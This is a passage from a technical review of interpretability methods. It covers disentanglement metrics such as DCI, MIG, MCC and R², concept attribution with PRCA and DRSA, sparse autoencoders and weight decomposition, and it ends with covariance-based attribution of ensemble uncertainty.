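Suppose two units have importances (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1) for two factors. The entropy of (0.9, 0.1) is 0.469 bits, so the first unit scores 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. The second unit scores 1. Each unit's importances add up to 1, so the units have equal weight and D = (0.531 + 1)/2 = 0.766. If the second unit had three times the total importance of the first, D would rise to 0.883, even though neither unit's score would change.

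Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns. Only the first unit helps predict the first factor, so that factor scores 1. The second factor has importances of 0.1 and 1, so it scores 0.56. Informativeness measures how accurately the probe predicts the factors.

The choice of probe can change the result considerably. Eastwood and Williams scored the same teapot codes with a lasso, a linear model that tries to use few inputs, and with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The β-VAE's disentanglement score was 0.66 with the lasso and 0.90 with the forest. An ordinary VAE scored 0.67 and 0.86, so the probe also changed which model ranked higher, although the lasso scores were almost equal.

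Eastwood and colleagues later turned this dependence into a score. They train probes of increasing complexity and record how quickly the error falls, which shows how easy the information is to use. On images of a robot arm that vary in seven factors, a plain autoencoder with a seven-unit code scored 0.92 for informativeness and 0.71 for ease of use. With a 500-unit code, it scored 1.0 and 0.93. Larger codes can look better on both measures, so the researchers recommend also reporting code size.

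**MIG**, the mutual information gap, comes from Chen and colleagues. For each factor, it takes the unit that carries the most information about it and subtracts the information carried by the runner-up:

MIG = average over j of [ I(c_best; z_j) − I(c_second; z_j) ] / H(z_j)

I is mutual information, and dividing by H(z_j), the entropy of the factor, keeps the score between 0 and 1. If a factor has 2 bits of entropy, and the best unit shares 1.5 bits with it and the runner-up shares 0.5 bits, the score is 0.5. As *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) notes, mutual information is highest whenever the unit and the factor have an invertible relationship, so in principle a unit that stores z³ scores as well as one that stores z.

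MIG measures compactness but not modularity. *FAVAE* (2019) warns that MIG can be large even when a single unit holds all the factors, and excludes such cases from its experiments.

**MCC**, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with a different unit and averages the absolute correlations. Of all the possible pairings π, it uses the one with the highest total:

MCC = (1/d) max_π ( |corr(z₁, c_π(1))| + … + |corr(z_d, c_π(d))| )

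*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the use of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) in this field to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. The name covers several measures. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation is highest for straight-line relationships, while a rank (Spearman) correlation is just as high for any curve that always rises or always falls. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) distinguishes a "strong" MCC, which compares the units as they are, from a "weak" one, which first applies the best linear transformation to the code. For a rotated pair of independent factors, the strong MCC is 0.71 and the weak MCC is 1, so a reported value means little unless the paper states which variant it used.

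**Linear R²** measures how much of each factor's variance a linear formula can predict from the whole code, averaged over the factors:

R²_j = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting z_j) / (variance of z_j)

The scores can differ widely even for simple codes. The values below hold for independent factors, unlimited data, and a DCI probe that recovers the factors exactly and whose importances add up to 1 for each factor.

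| Code | DCI disentanglement | MIG | MCC | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors reordered and rescaled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two Gaussian factors rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Two angles (−180° to 180°), each stored as a sine and a cosine | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Two yes/no factors packed into one unit with the values 0 to 3, and one unused unit | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

MIG gives the maximum score to the packed code, even though its only active unit mixes both factors, and zero to the sines and cosines, even though they never mix factors. R² gives the maximum score to the rotated code. Of these scores, DCI's disentanglement score comes closest to what attribution requires, because it measures whether each unit could have a meaningful label.

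### Testing the scores themselves

In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (February 2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues tested how far these scores can be trusted. Of the 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 that they surveyed, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R², two on DCI and none on MIG.

For their tests, they drew random values for the factors and computed codes from them by formula, rather than training encoders. They therefore knew exactly how mixed each code was, and could attribute any wrong score to the metric rather than to poor training. The tests usually used five factors, 1,000 examples and five repeats.

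Joshi and colleagues use a resistor to explain why the right answer isn't always obvious. Four quantities describe it: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Instruments can measure all four, but two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))

V = IR

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α depends on the material. T and I determine R and V, so the system has only two degrees of freedom. A code that stores only T and I loses no information, and a code that stores all four quantities is also correct, but a code that stores only T and R loses the current. A score that counts recovered factors would rate the two-unit codes the same, because each stores two of the four quantities.

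**Correlated factors.** MCC rises when the true factors are correlated, even if the code stays equally mixed. Suppose each unit contains its own factor plus half of the other:

c₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂

c₂ = 0.5z₁ + z₂

If both factors have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive gives

MCC = (1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

This is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. In the experiments, MCC for mixed codes rose as high as 0.97. DCI's disentanglement score, by contrast, fell almost to zero under moderate mixing, which made a code that still contained all the information hard to distinguish from a useless one. R² depended very little on the correlation, but it can't distinguish a linear mix from separate factors.

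**Missing factors.** If a code keeps only one of ten independent factors, MCC is still 1 because it scores only the matched pair. R² drops to about 0.1, the fraction of factors kept.

Joshi and colleagues contradict themselves about how DCI's disentanglement score behaves when factors are missing. They prove that the score stays perfect, because no unit helps to predict a missing factor, so the factor gets no importance and drops out of the weighted average. Their opening chart also shows a perfect score with nine of ten factors missing. However, they describe the score in their detailed experiment as declining steadily as factors disappear.

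The conflict may come from how the importances are scaled. In Eastwood and colleagues' version, the importances for each factor must add up to 1, so a missing factor's importances would be scaled-up noise, which looks like mixing. DCI's informativeness score does fall when factors are missing, so it needs to appear next to the disentanglement score.

Leaving out a redundant factor should not lower a disentanglement score. When one factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1 without it. But both scores fell when the omitted factor depended on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance. None of the tested scores handled that case correctly.

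**More units than factors.** Adding units can raise or lower a score without changing what the code separates. DCI's disentanglement score for a linear mix of all the factors rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten. By contrast, when codes spread each factor over its own group of units, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to 0.65 with ten, although each group still determined its factor completely. R² collapsed for one code with nonlinear units. The paper's opening chart nevertheless lists R² as robust to extra units, but its summary table marks it as a failure, and the table fits the detailed results better.

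**Random codes.** A code of pure noise should score zero, but MCC picks the best match for each factor, and in a small sample some units will match by luck. For m random units and n examples, Joshi and colleagues estimate that MCC will be at least around

√(2 ln m / n)

when there are many more units than factors. This approaches zero as the sample grows. In a test with as many units as factors and twice as many examples as units, noise scored 0.83. They advise against trusting MCC when there is more than one unit for every ten examples, a limit that researchers studying language models can easily exceed, since a layer may have 4,096 units and they may have only a few hundred labelled examples.

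That ratio is only a rough guide. The formula gives noise in 4,096 units a score of about 0.18 on 500 examples, far below 0.83, even though the units outnumber the examples eight to one. It is safer to compare a code's score with the scores of random codes of the same size, as Joshi and colleagues also recommend. R² stayed near zero on noise because they measured it on examples the probe had not seen. DCI rose moderately in small samples.

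Their summary of the tests, leaving out some less common scores, is as follows:

| Score | Correlated factors | Missing or redundant factors | Extra units | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly passes | Partly passes | Fails | Partly passes |
| R² | Passes | Partly passes | Fails | Passes |
| MIG | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly passes |

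R² performs best, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it when factors are correlated, but it tests for a weaker property than the other scores do. A high R² shows that the information is present and easy to extract. That may be enough for predicting the factors, but it doesn't justify naming each unit in a table of attributions.

### Data without a list of factors

Researchers need to know the true factors to compute any of these scores, so they can't apply them directly to most real data. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) describes the underlying features of natural language as poorly defined. A sentence has a topic, a tense and a tone, but nobody has a complete list of such properties, and two linguists might divide them differently.

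Researchers can still compare training runs with each other. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) uses MCC to do this, as well as to compare the learned code with known factors. A consistently high MCC between runs means that the random starting point doesn't change the code much, but it can't establish that the code is right. Two runs might learn the same mixture of factors because they share the same design and data.

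Real factors are also correlated. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) give the example that a banana is usually yellow and a strawberry almost never is. Suppose half the pictures show bananas and half show strawberries, and 90% of each fruit have their usual colour, yellow or red, while the other 10% have the colours swapped. A unit that stores only shape would then fail a strict test of modularity, because it also carries 0.531 bits of information about colour. A perfect code, with one unit for shape and one for colour, would also score poorly on MIG. For each factor, the best unit carries 1 bit and the runner-up carries 0.531, so MIG is only 0.469.

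Almudévar and Ortega avoid this problem by asking what a unit adds once its own factor is known. If x is the image, z the factor and c the unit, they require

I(c; x | z) = 0

I(z; x | c) = 0

The upper condition, minimality, is that the unit contains no information about the image beyond its factor. This excludes other factors as well as nuisances such as shadows. The lower condition, sufficiency, is that the unit contains all the information in the image about the factor. The shape unit meets both conditions, because once the fruit is known to be a banana, the unit adds no information about its colour. In experiments, a measure based on these conditions worked for both independent and dependent factors, while existing scores failed when the factors were dependent. The measure still requires labels for the factors.

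Correlation between properties can also make a perfect score impossible. In the example based on Łazęcka and Szczurek's formulas, which has two correlated properties, a method that requires uncorrelated units could reach an MCC of at most 0.95. The missing 0.05 would come from that requirement, not from poor training.

Even with perfect labels, someone has to decide how finely to divide the data. "Wolf's fur" may be a good enough factor to explain why a network was unsure about a photograph. But an engineer who suspects the network relies too heavily on white fur would want colour and texture in separate units. A code that passes a test with the broad label could fail one with the finer labels, as the grid code did when horizontal and vertical moves counted separately.

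### When the scores are informative

One reason to keep these metrics is that they fail predictably. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, DCI and R² all reliable if the factors are independent, the code has as many units as there are factors, and the sample is large enough. With twice as many units as factors, the separated codes they tested still scored high on all three metrics, and DCI and MCC penalised the linear mix. MCC also needs few examples when the code is small. With five factors, it usually stabilised by 100 examples, whereas DCI needed about 500.

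These experiments exclude codes with random noise, such as the sampled codes of a VAE, and factors with distinct categories, such as shape. Joshi and colleagues also built every code by formula, so their experiments don't show how often trained networks produce the codes that cause the worst errors.

Several scores together can reveal the kind of failure. Eastwood and colleagues worked out what perfect scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) imply about identifiability when a code has as many units as factors. If a linear probe predicts the factors perfectly, the code matches them up to order and sign, once all variables are scaled to the same variance. With a nonlinear probe, each unit can be a different invertible function of its factor. If a linear probe recovers every factor but disentanglement is low, the code is a linear mix of the factors.

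The nonlinear result assumes that an importance of zero means the probe doesn't use the unit. Some importance measures average over many examples, so a unit that helps on some and hurts on others can get an importance of zero even though the probe depends on it.

Recent papers increasingly choose a score that fits the claim they are testing. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of each separate factor, and R² where it guarantees recovery only of the space that the factors span. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports three versions of MCC together with R² and DCI, and states which changes to a code leave each score unchanged. A reader can then tell whether a low MCC comes from a curved relationship, which would not lower a rank correlation, or from mixing, which would not lower R².

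*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* tested its method on 3D shapes after adding correlations between one, two or three pairs of factors. DCI fell from 0.837 to about 0.80 in each case, which the paper presents as evidence that the method copes with correlated factors. The original score varied by about 0.1 across three training runs, so the drop could be due to chance. A larger drop wouldn't have shown that the method had failed either, because correlation can lower DCI even when the code is equally well separated.

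## How is an output divided among the features of a trained network?

Most networks that people want to explain are already trained, and nobody designed their units to follow separate factors. Researchers therefore have to find the features in the network and then work out how much each one contributed to an output. Their methods can divide any number that the network computes among its features, but they do not separate kinds of uncertainty.

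### From pixels to concepts

The simplest approach is to score the inputs. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes. An important pixel can get a score of zero if the output has already levelled off. Integrated gradients avoids this by using gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the photograph. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the backward method of Bach and colleagues, divides each unit's score among the units that fed into it. In the simplest version, each of those units gets a share proportional to its contribution.

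All three methods produce a heatmap with one score per pixel, but a pixel can matter for several reasons. Suppose a pixel on an orange shirt adds 2 to a network's "basketball" score because it belongs to a sports outfit, and 1 because its colour resembles a ball's. The heatmap shows only the total of 3. If the colour had instead subtracted 2, the heatmap would show 0, as if the pixel didn't matter.

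Chormai and colleagues divide the output in two steps. They first attribute it to concepts in a middle layer, which gives each concept k a relevance R_k. They then attribute each R_k to the pixels, which gives a score R_pk for every pair of pixel p and concept k. If the network meets some assumptions beyond conservation, a pixel's scores for all the concepts add up to its score in the ordinary heatmap, so the shirt pixel's score of 3 would split into 2 for the outfit and 1 for the colour.

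This requires a layer with separate concepts, and most layers mix them. Chormai and colleagues therefore insert a "virtual layer" that changes the coordinates and then changes them back. If a is the list of a layer's D activations and U is an orthogonal matrix, then

a′ = U Uᵀ a = a

An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, and its transpose Uᵀ reverses the change, so the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Between the two operations, the activity is in new coordinates. The method groups the columns of U into blocks U₁ to U_K, one for each concept, and a block can cover several dimensions. The relevance of concept k is

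R_k = (U_kᵀ a)ᵀ (U_kᵀ c)

The context vector c describes how strongly the output responds to each unit. For Gradient × Input, c is the gradient. For LRP, it is each active unit's relevance divided by its activation. A concept gets a high score only if it is active and the output responds to it.

Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 1, and LRP gives them scores of 3 and −1, for an output of 2. Then c = (1, −1). Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

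| Direction | Activity | Response | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

The relevances still add up to 2, as they would for any orthogonal matrix. The direction with more activity has zero relevance because the output doesn't depend on it.

### Choosing subspaces by their relevance

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find important directions in data, picks those along which the activations vary most. Some of that variation may not affect the output. The brightness of the floor might differ greatly between photographs, for example, without changing the "basketball" score. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), one of two methods that Chormai and colleagues propose, picks the directions with the highest average relevance instead. These are the leading eigenvectors of the average of

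a cᵀ + c aᵀ

so PRCA is about as easy to compute as PCA. If c equals a, PRCA becomes PCA without the usual step of subtracting the mean.

Their other method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), splits the activity into several subspaces at once. It favours subspaces that are highly relevant to some images over subspaces that are slightly relevant to all of them, and an even balance of relevance between subspaces. It does this by averaging differently across images and across subspaces. For example, the scores (4, 0) and (2, 2) have the same ordinary mean. Across images, DRSA uses the root mean square, which is 2.83 for (4, 0) and 2 for (2, 2). Across subspaces, it averages the square roots and squares the result, which gives 1 for (4, 0) and 2 for (2, 2). Negative relevance counts as zero. DRSA starts from a random orthogonal matrix and improves it step by step.

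DRSA, applied to the image classifier VGG16, split the "basketball" heatmap into court, outfits, faces and ball. The outfits have a single relevance score for the whole picture, and LRP then divides that score among the pixels.

Chormai and colleagues tested the methods by removing small patches from images, starting with the most relevant, and recording how quickly the output fell. A lower score means a faster fall and a better explanation. With only one direction of VGG16's activity kept, PRCA scored 5.36, PCA 7.92 and a random direction 9.28. PRCA's score was also better than the 5.97 for an explanation based on all the activity, perhaps because the discarded directions contained evidence against the label. On a newer network, NFNet-F0, PRCA scored 3.84, slightly worse than the 3.75 for all the activity.

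To test DRSA, they removed the most relevant patches for each of four subspaces in parallel. All the scores below use LRP:

| Subspaces | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary heatmap) | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| DRSA with c replaced by a | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

Taking the output's response into account helped on VGG16 but made no difference on NFNet-F0, and the difference on ResNet18 is within the reported error of up to 0.40. On VGG16, random subspaces alone account for 1.90 of the 3.16-point improvement over an ordinary heatmap, and that part can't come from meaningful concepts. Concepts also score higher on this test when they occupy different parts of the picture, so separating the shape and colour of the same shirt would raise the score little, although an ordinary heatmap is least informative in such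 cases.

A more practical test used a spurious cue that VGG16 had learned. The network associated cartons with watermarks in Chinese characters, which appeared on many of its training pictures of cartons. One of four DRSA subspaces responded to the watermark. The relevance assigned to this subspace separated images where the network relied on the watermark from other images with a score of 0.909, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An older method that clusters whole heatmaps scored 0.842.

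Chormai and colleagues then measured how far the watermark subspace's relevance exceeded its average for cartons, and subtracted only that excess from the "carton" output. They tested this on pictures of cartons and four classes that the network often confused with cartons, after adding watermarks to 25% of the pictures in those four classes. The watermarks cut accuracy from about 82% to 76%, and the subtraction regained 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the network's last layer on watermarked pictures regained 4.8 points but required making such pictures, whereas the subtraction only required someone to look at the subspaces and recognise the watermark.

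Heatmaps can also be manipulated by changing a picture too slightly to see, so that its heatmap resembles that of an unrelated picture while the output stays about the same. In tests on pictures of Tibetan terriers, the leading PRCA direction preserved much of the original heatmap.

Non-negative matrix factorisation is another common way to find concepts. It takes a table A of activations, with a row for each image patch and a column for each unit, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

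A ≈ W H

Each row of H is a concept, which is a pattern of activity across the units, and each row of W lists how much of each concept a patch contains. For instance, a patch with activations (2, 2, 2) is the sum of the concepts (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Concepts can only be added together, which often makes them recognisable as parts of an object. But like PCA, the method fits the activations without using the output, so a researcher still has to work out which concepts affected the output.

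### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

No rotation can fully separate features in superposition, because there are more of them than dimensions. Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features as arrows of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own arrow is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. When two features are active together at strength 1, each gives a reading of 0.5, half its true strength. Superposition therefore causes fewer errors when few features are active at a time.

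A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, uses this sparsity to look for the features. For a layer's activity x, it computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder's output z lists the strength of each feature. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The decoder adds up the active features to rebuild the activity as x̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

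where λ sets the price of using more features. Some versions limit the number of active features directly: TopK keeps the k largest values for each token, and BatchTopK keeps an average of k across a batch. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries 32 times as large as the layer, which gave 73,728 features for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B.

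If d_i is the column of W_dec for feature i, the reconstruction is a sum:

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m

With the gradient of the output as the context vector c, a feature's estimated contribution is z_i(d_i · c), which is Gradient × Input applied to features. The reconstruction error e = x − x̂ needs its own entry, e · c, or the scores won't add up. If two features contribute 3 and −1 and the error contributes 0.4, then the features account for only 2 of the total of 2.4. (This leaves out the constant b_dec.)

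This calculation assumes that the output keeps responding at the same rate, but later layers may change that rate. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute a feature's direct effect by applying the model's final weights to d_i. The result shows which tokens the feature makes more likely, but leaves out any effect that passes through the layers between the feature and the output.

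Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the text that activates it, but that text doesn't show what the feature does. A feature that is active on legal documents might help predict legal terms, change which earlier words the model attends to, or have no effect on the output. Researchers can test this more directly by suppressing the feature. They set z_i to zero, which subtracts z_i d_i from the layer's activity, and run the rest of the model again. Nothing else has changed at that layer, so any difference in the output comes from the feature.

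Liu and Deng suppressed 100 features per layer in selected layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their calculations had linked each feature to a group of related tokens, such as "freezing" and "frozen". They compared each linked feature with one of similar size that was active at the same position but had no such group. In every layer, suppressing the linked feature had a larger effect on its top token in at least 88% of pairs. The median effects were 0.8 to 7.1 logits (tokens' raw scores before conversion to probabilities), compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

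These tests used the text that activated each feature most, so typical effects are probably smaller. Only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models Liu and Deng studied met the criteria for a token group, and that share depends on the thresholds they set.

Removing features one at a time can miss a shared contribution. Suppose an output equals the larger of two feature strengths, and both are 1. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0.

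### What the features leave out

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) found that a BatchTopK SAE with 40 active features per token explained 72% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The other 28% was in the error term, but the error term's share of the output could be larger or smaller than 28%. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier result that replacing the activity of a single GPT-4 layer with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE made the model perform as if it had received 10% of its training compute.

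*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides an SAE's error into a part that a linear formula can predict from the layer's activity and a part that it can't. The predictable part seems to consist mostly of features that the SAE hasn't learned, along with activity that isn't sparse. The SAE itself seems to introduce most of the rest. Training on a narrower subject reduces the predictable part. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and linear formulas could predict less of it.

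An SAE can have a small reconstruction error and still learn the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activity from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The failure isn't inevitable, since TopK recovered 99.9% when every feature was equally common.

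Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on how easily a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing particular facts (0.73 against 0.72). The least restricted version could still learn, because its feature directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees. Even so, good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

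### Features that change between dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Llama 3 8B had a close match in the other run, compared with 42% in an SAE with about 33,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Larger SAEs overlapped less between runs. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in only one run.

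Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to find out which features change between runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Their matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder directions. More training reduced the instability, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

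Suppressing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than suppressing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features' individual directions changed from run to run, but they lay in much the same subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data by placing 20 of 100 known features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but learned different directions within the plane each time. As with the 45-degree rotation of size and position, the data support the plane but not a particular pair of directions in it. A group's total attribution score may therefore be more dependable than the scores of its members.

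The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Stopping training when reconstruction levels off would therefore produce a very different list of features from training on all 500 million tokens.

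Dictionary size affects what counts as one feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. Others duplicated or combined existing features. The researchers then trained an SAE on another SAE's decoder directions, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

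The sparsity penalty encourages combined features such as "blue square". A blue square activates two features in a dictionary that separates colours from shapes, but only one in a dictionary with a "blue square" feature. Three colours and three shapes need six features if they are separate and nine if they are combined, so a larger dictionary has room for the combinations. An attribution could then give a single score to "blue square" even if only the colour affected the output.

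The penalty also causes splitting, in which a general feature such as "punctuation" is replaced by separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Absorption is harder to notice. Bussmann and colleagues describe a feature for female words and names that stopped responding to "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a separate "Lily" feature. If the female feature's attribution score were zero on a sentence about Lily, a reader might wrongly conclude that the model did not use gender.

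### Newer training objectives

Bussmann and colleagues propose Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to reduce splitting and absorption. Their main version has 65,536 features, and training requires the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activity on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The early features must therefore cover "Lily" themselves, because the first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activity without any later feature.

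They tested this with features for a word's first letter. With 40 active features per token, their method had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and needed one feature per letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

Matryoshka SAEs also did better on two tests of whether suppressing features removes one concept without affecting others. Those gains are weak evidence of improvement, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) showed that scores on both tests could fall as an SAE received more training. Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure, so the audit doesn't undermine the absorption result. But Matryoshka was one of the three types that recovered only 7–9% of the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that fixing absorption isn't enough.

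Other objectives give similar improvements. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy and reports about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for inconsistent use of features across examples. It had the lowest rates of splitting and absorption among the methods that kept reconstruction high, which did not include Matryoshka.

The choice of sparsity rule also involves a trade-off between feature stability and explained variance. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of the features in the original SAE design, which uses the penalty λ, were stable and almost none were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. They could avoid most of this loss by collecting features from many TopK runs, keeping the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly training a new SAE that started from them.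 This method requires training many SAEs to produce one.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

SAEs describe a layer's activity but not the calculations that produce it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed dividing up the network's weights instead. The components should add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and most of them should be unnecessary for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) developed the approach further, and Bushnaq and colleagues then applied it to a whole language model.

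Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part responds to one pattern V in the incoming activity and produces one pattern U. (Here U and V are vectors, not the blocks of Chormai and colleagues' orthogonal matrix.) Training keeps the remainder Δ small. The matrix's output is W times its input, so the contributions of the parts and the remainder add up exactly to that output.

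A helper network estimates which parts are necessary for each token. The model's output should stay nearly the same when any combination of the other parts is weakened or removed. Training tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones. This catches cases that a simpler test would miss, such as two parts that cancel each other. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as necessary.

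The same rule discourages splitting one general part into many narrow copies. Suppose VPD did this and marked only one copy as necessary for each input. Some tests would leave the copies marked unnecessary switched on, and together they would make the output too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, VPD always used about 6,500 to 7,000. The sparse dictionaries they compared it with used almost every available feature.

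When VPD was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the model needed an average of 205 parts per token, about 2% of those in use. Some parts had clear roles. One was largely responsible for the model's attention to recent tokens, which is spread over several attention heads (the units that move information between tokens). Removing that part sharply reduced this attention.

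With all its parts active, the decomposed model performed about as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the parts marked as necessary active, it performed about as well as the original had after 12%, so a short explanation based on those parts would leave out much of what the model had learned. The decomposition also failed under a longer search for damaging combinations, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original outputs rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

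Some parts also appeared to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the incoming activity pointed along V or against it. Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of neurons separately, and an attribution may likewise need separate scores for the two directions of these parts.

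## How is disagreement between models attributed to features?

Each method in the previous section takes a number that one network computes and divides it among features. The variance of an ensemble depends on how its members' outputs differ. A feature that adds 3 to every member's output raises the average prediction by 3 but doesn't change the variance. Averaging the members' attributions explains the average prediction, but it removes the differences between members that the variance measures.

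A variance is also hard to divide among single features. The output of a linear model is a sum with one term per feature, so every feature has an obvious share. A variance involves squares of such sums. If two features contribute b and c, the square of their sum is b² + 2bc + c², and the middle term depends on both features. Bley and colleagues call such terms second-order effects and designed their method to find them. The method divides only the epistemic part of the uncertainty among features and does not separate it from other kinds of uncertainty.

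### From products of outputs to a covariance

Take M members with outputs y₁ to y_M and a mean output ȳ. The variance is

s² = (1/M) Σ_m (y_m − ȳ)²

Multiplying out the squares turns this into a weighted sum of products of two outputs:

s² = Σ_m Σ_n b_mn y_m y_n

The weight b_mn is 1/M − 1/M² when m and n are the same member, and −1/M² otherwise. With two members, the sum is ¼y₁² + ¼y₂² − ½y₁y₂, which is the square of half the difference between y₁ and y₂.

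If the attribution method is linear, one can attribute each product separately and add up the results with the same weights. That leaves the question of how to attribute a product. Let r_im be the contribution of feature i to the output of member m. When each member's contributions add up to its output,

y_m y_n = Σ_i Σ_j r_im r_jn

so each pair of features i and j has its own term, r_im r_jn. Bley and colleagues give the pair that term as its score. For linear models this is simply the algebra of the product. For deep networks it is a proposal, which they defend by the properties it preserves.

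Adding up the products with their weights gives the score of each pair for the whole variance:

R_ij = (1/M) Σ_m r_im r_jm − r̄_i r̄_j

Here r̄_i is the average contribution of feature i across the members. The right-hand side is a covariance, so one can explain an ensemble's variance by explaining each member's prediction with an ordinary method and computing the covariance of those explanations across the members. Bley and colleagues call the result CovLRP when the ordinary method is LRP and CovGI when it is Gradient × Input. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of members. The same formula works for Monte Carlo dropout, where each random pass counts as a member.

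If each member's attributions add up to its output, the entries of R add up to s², so the method satisfies conservation whenever the underlying attribution method does. Irrelevance also carries over, meaning that a feature with a score of zero in every member has a score of zero in every pair that includes it.

With methods that use a baseline, such as integrated gradients, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, so the entries of R add up to the variance of that change. Suppose two members output 5 and 3 at the baseline, and 6 and 4 at the input. Their outputs at the input have a variance of 1, but both changed by 1, so the entries of R add up to 0. For R to conserve the variance of the outputs, the members should agree at the baseline.

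In the linear case, with y_m = w_1m x_1 + … + w_dm x_d, the scores are

R_ij = Cov(w_i, w_j) x_i x_j

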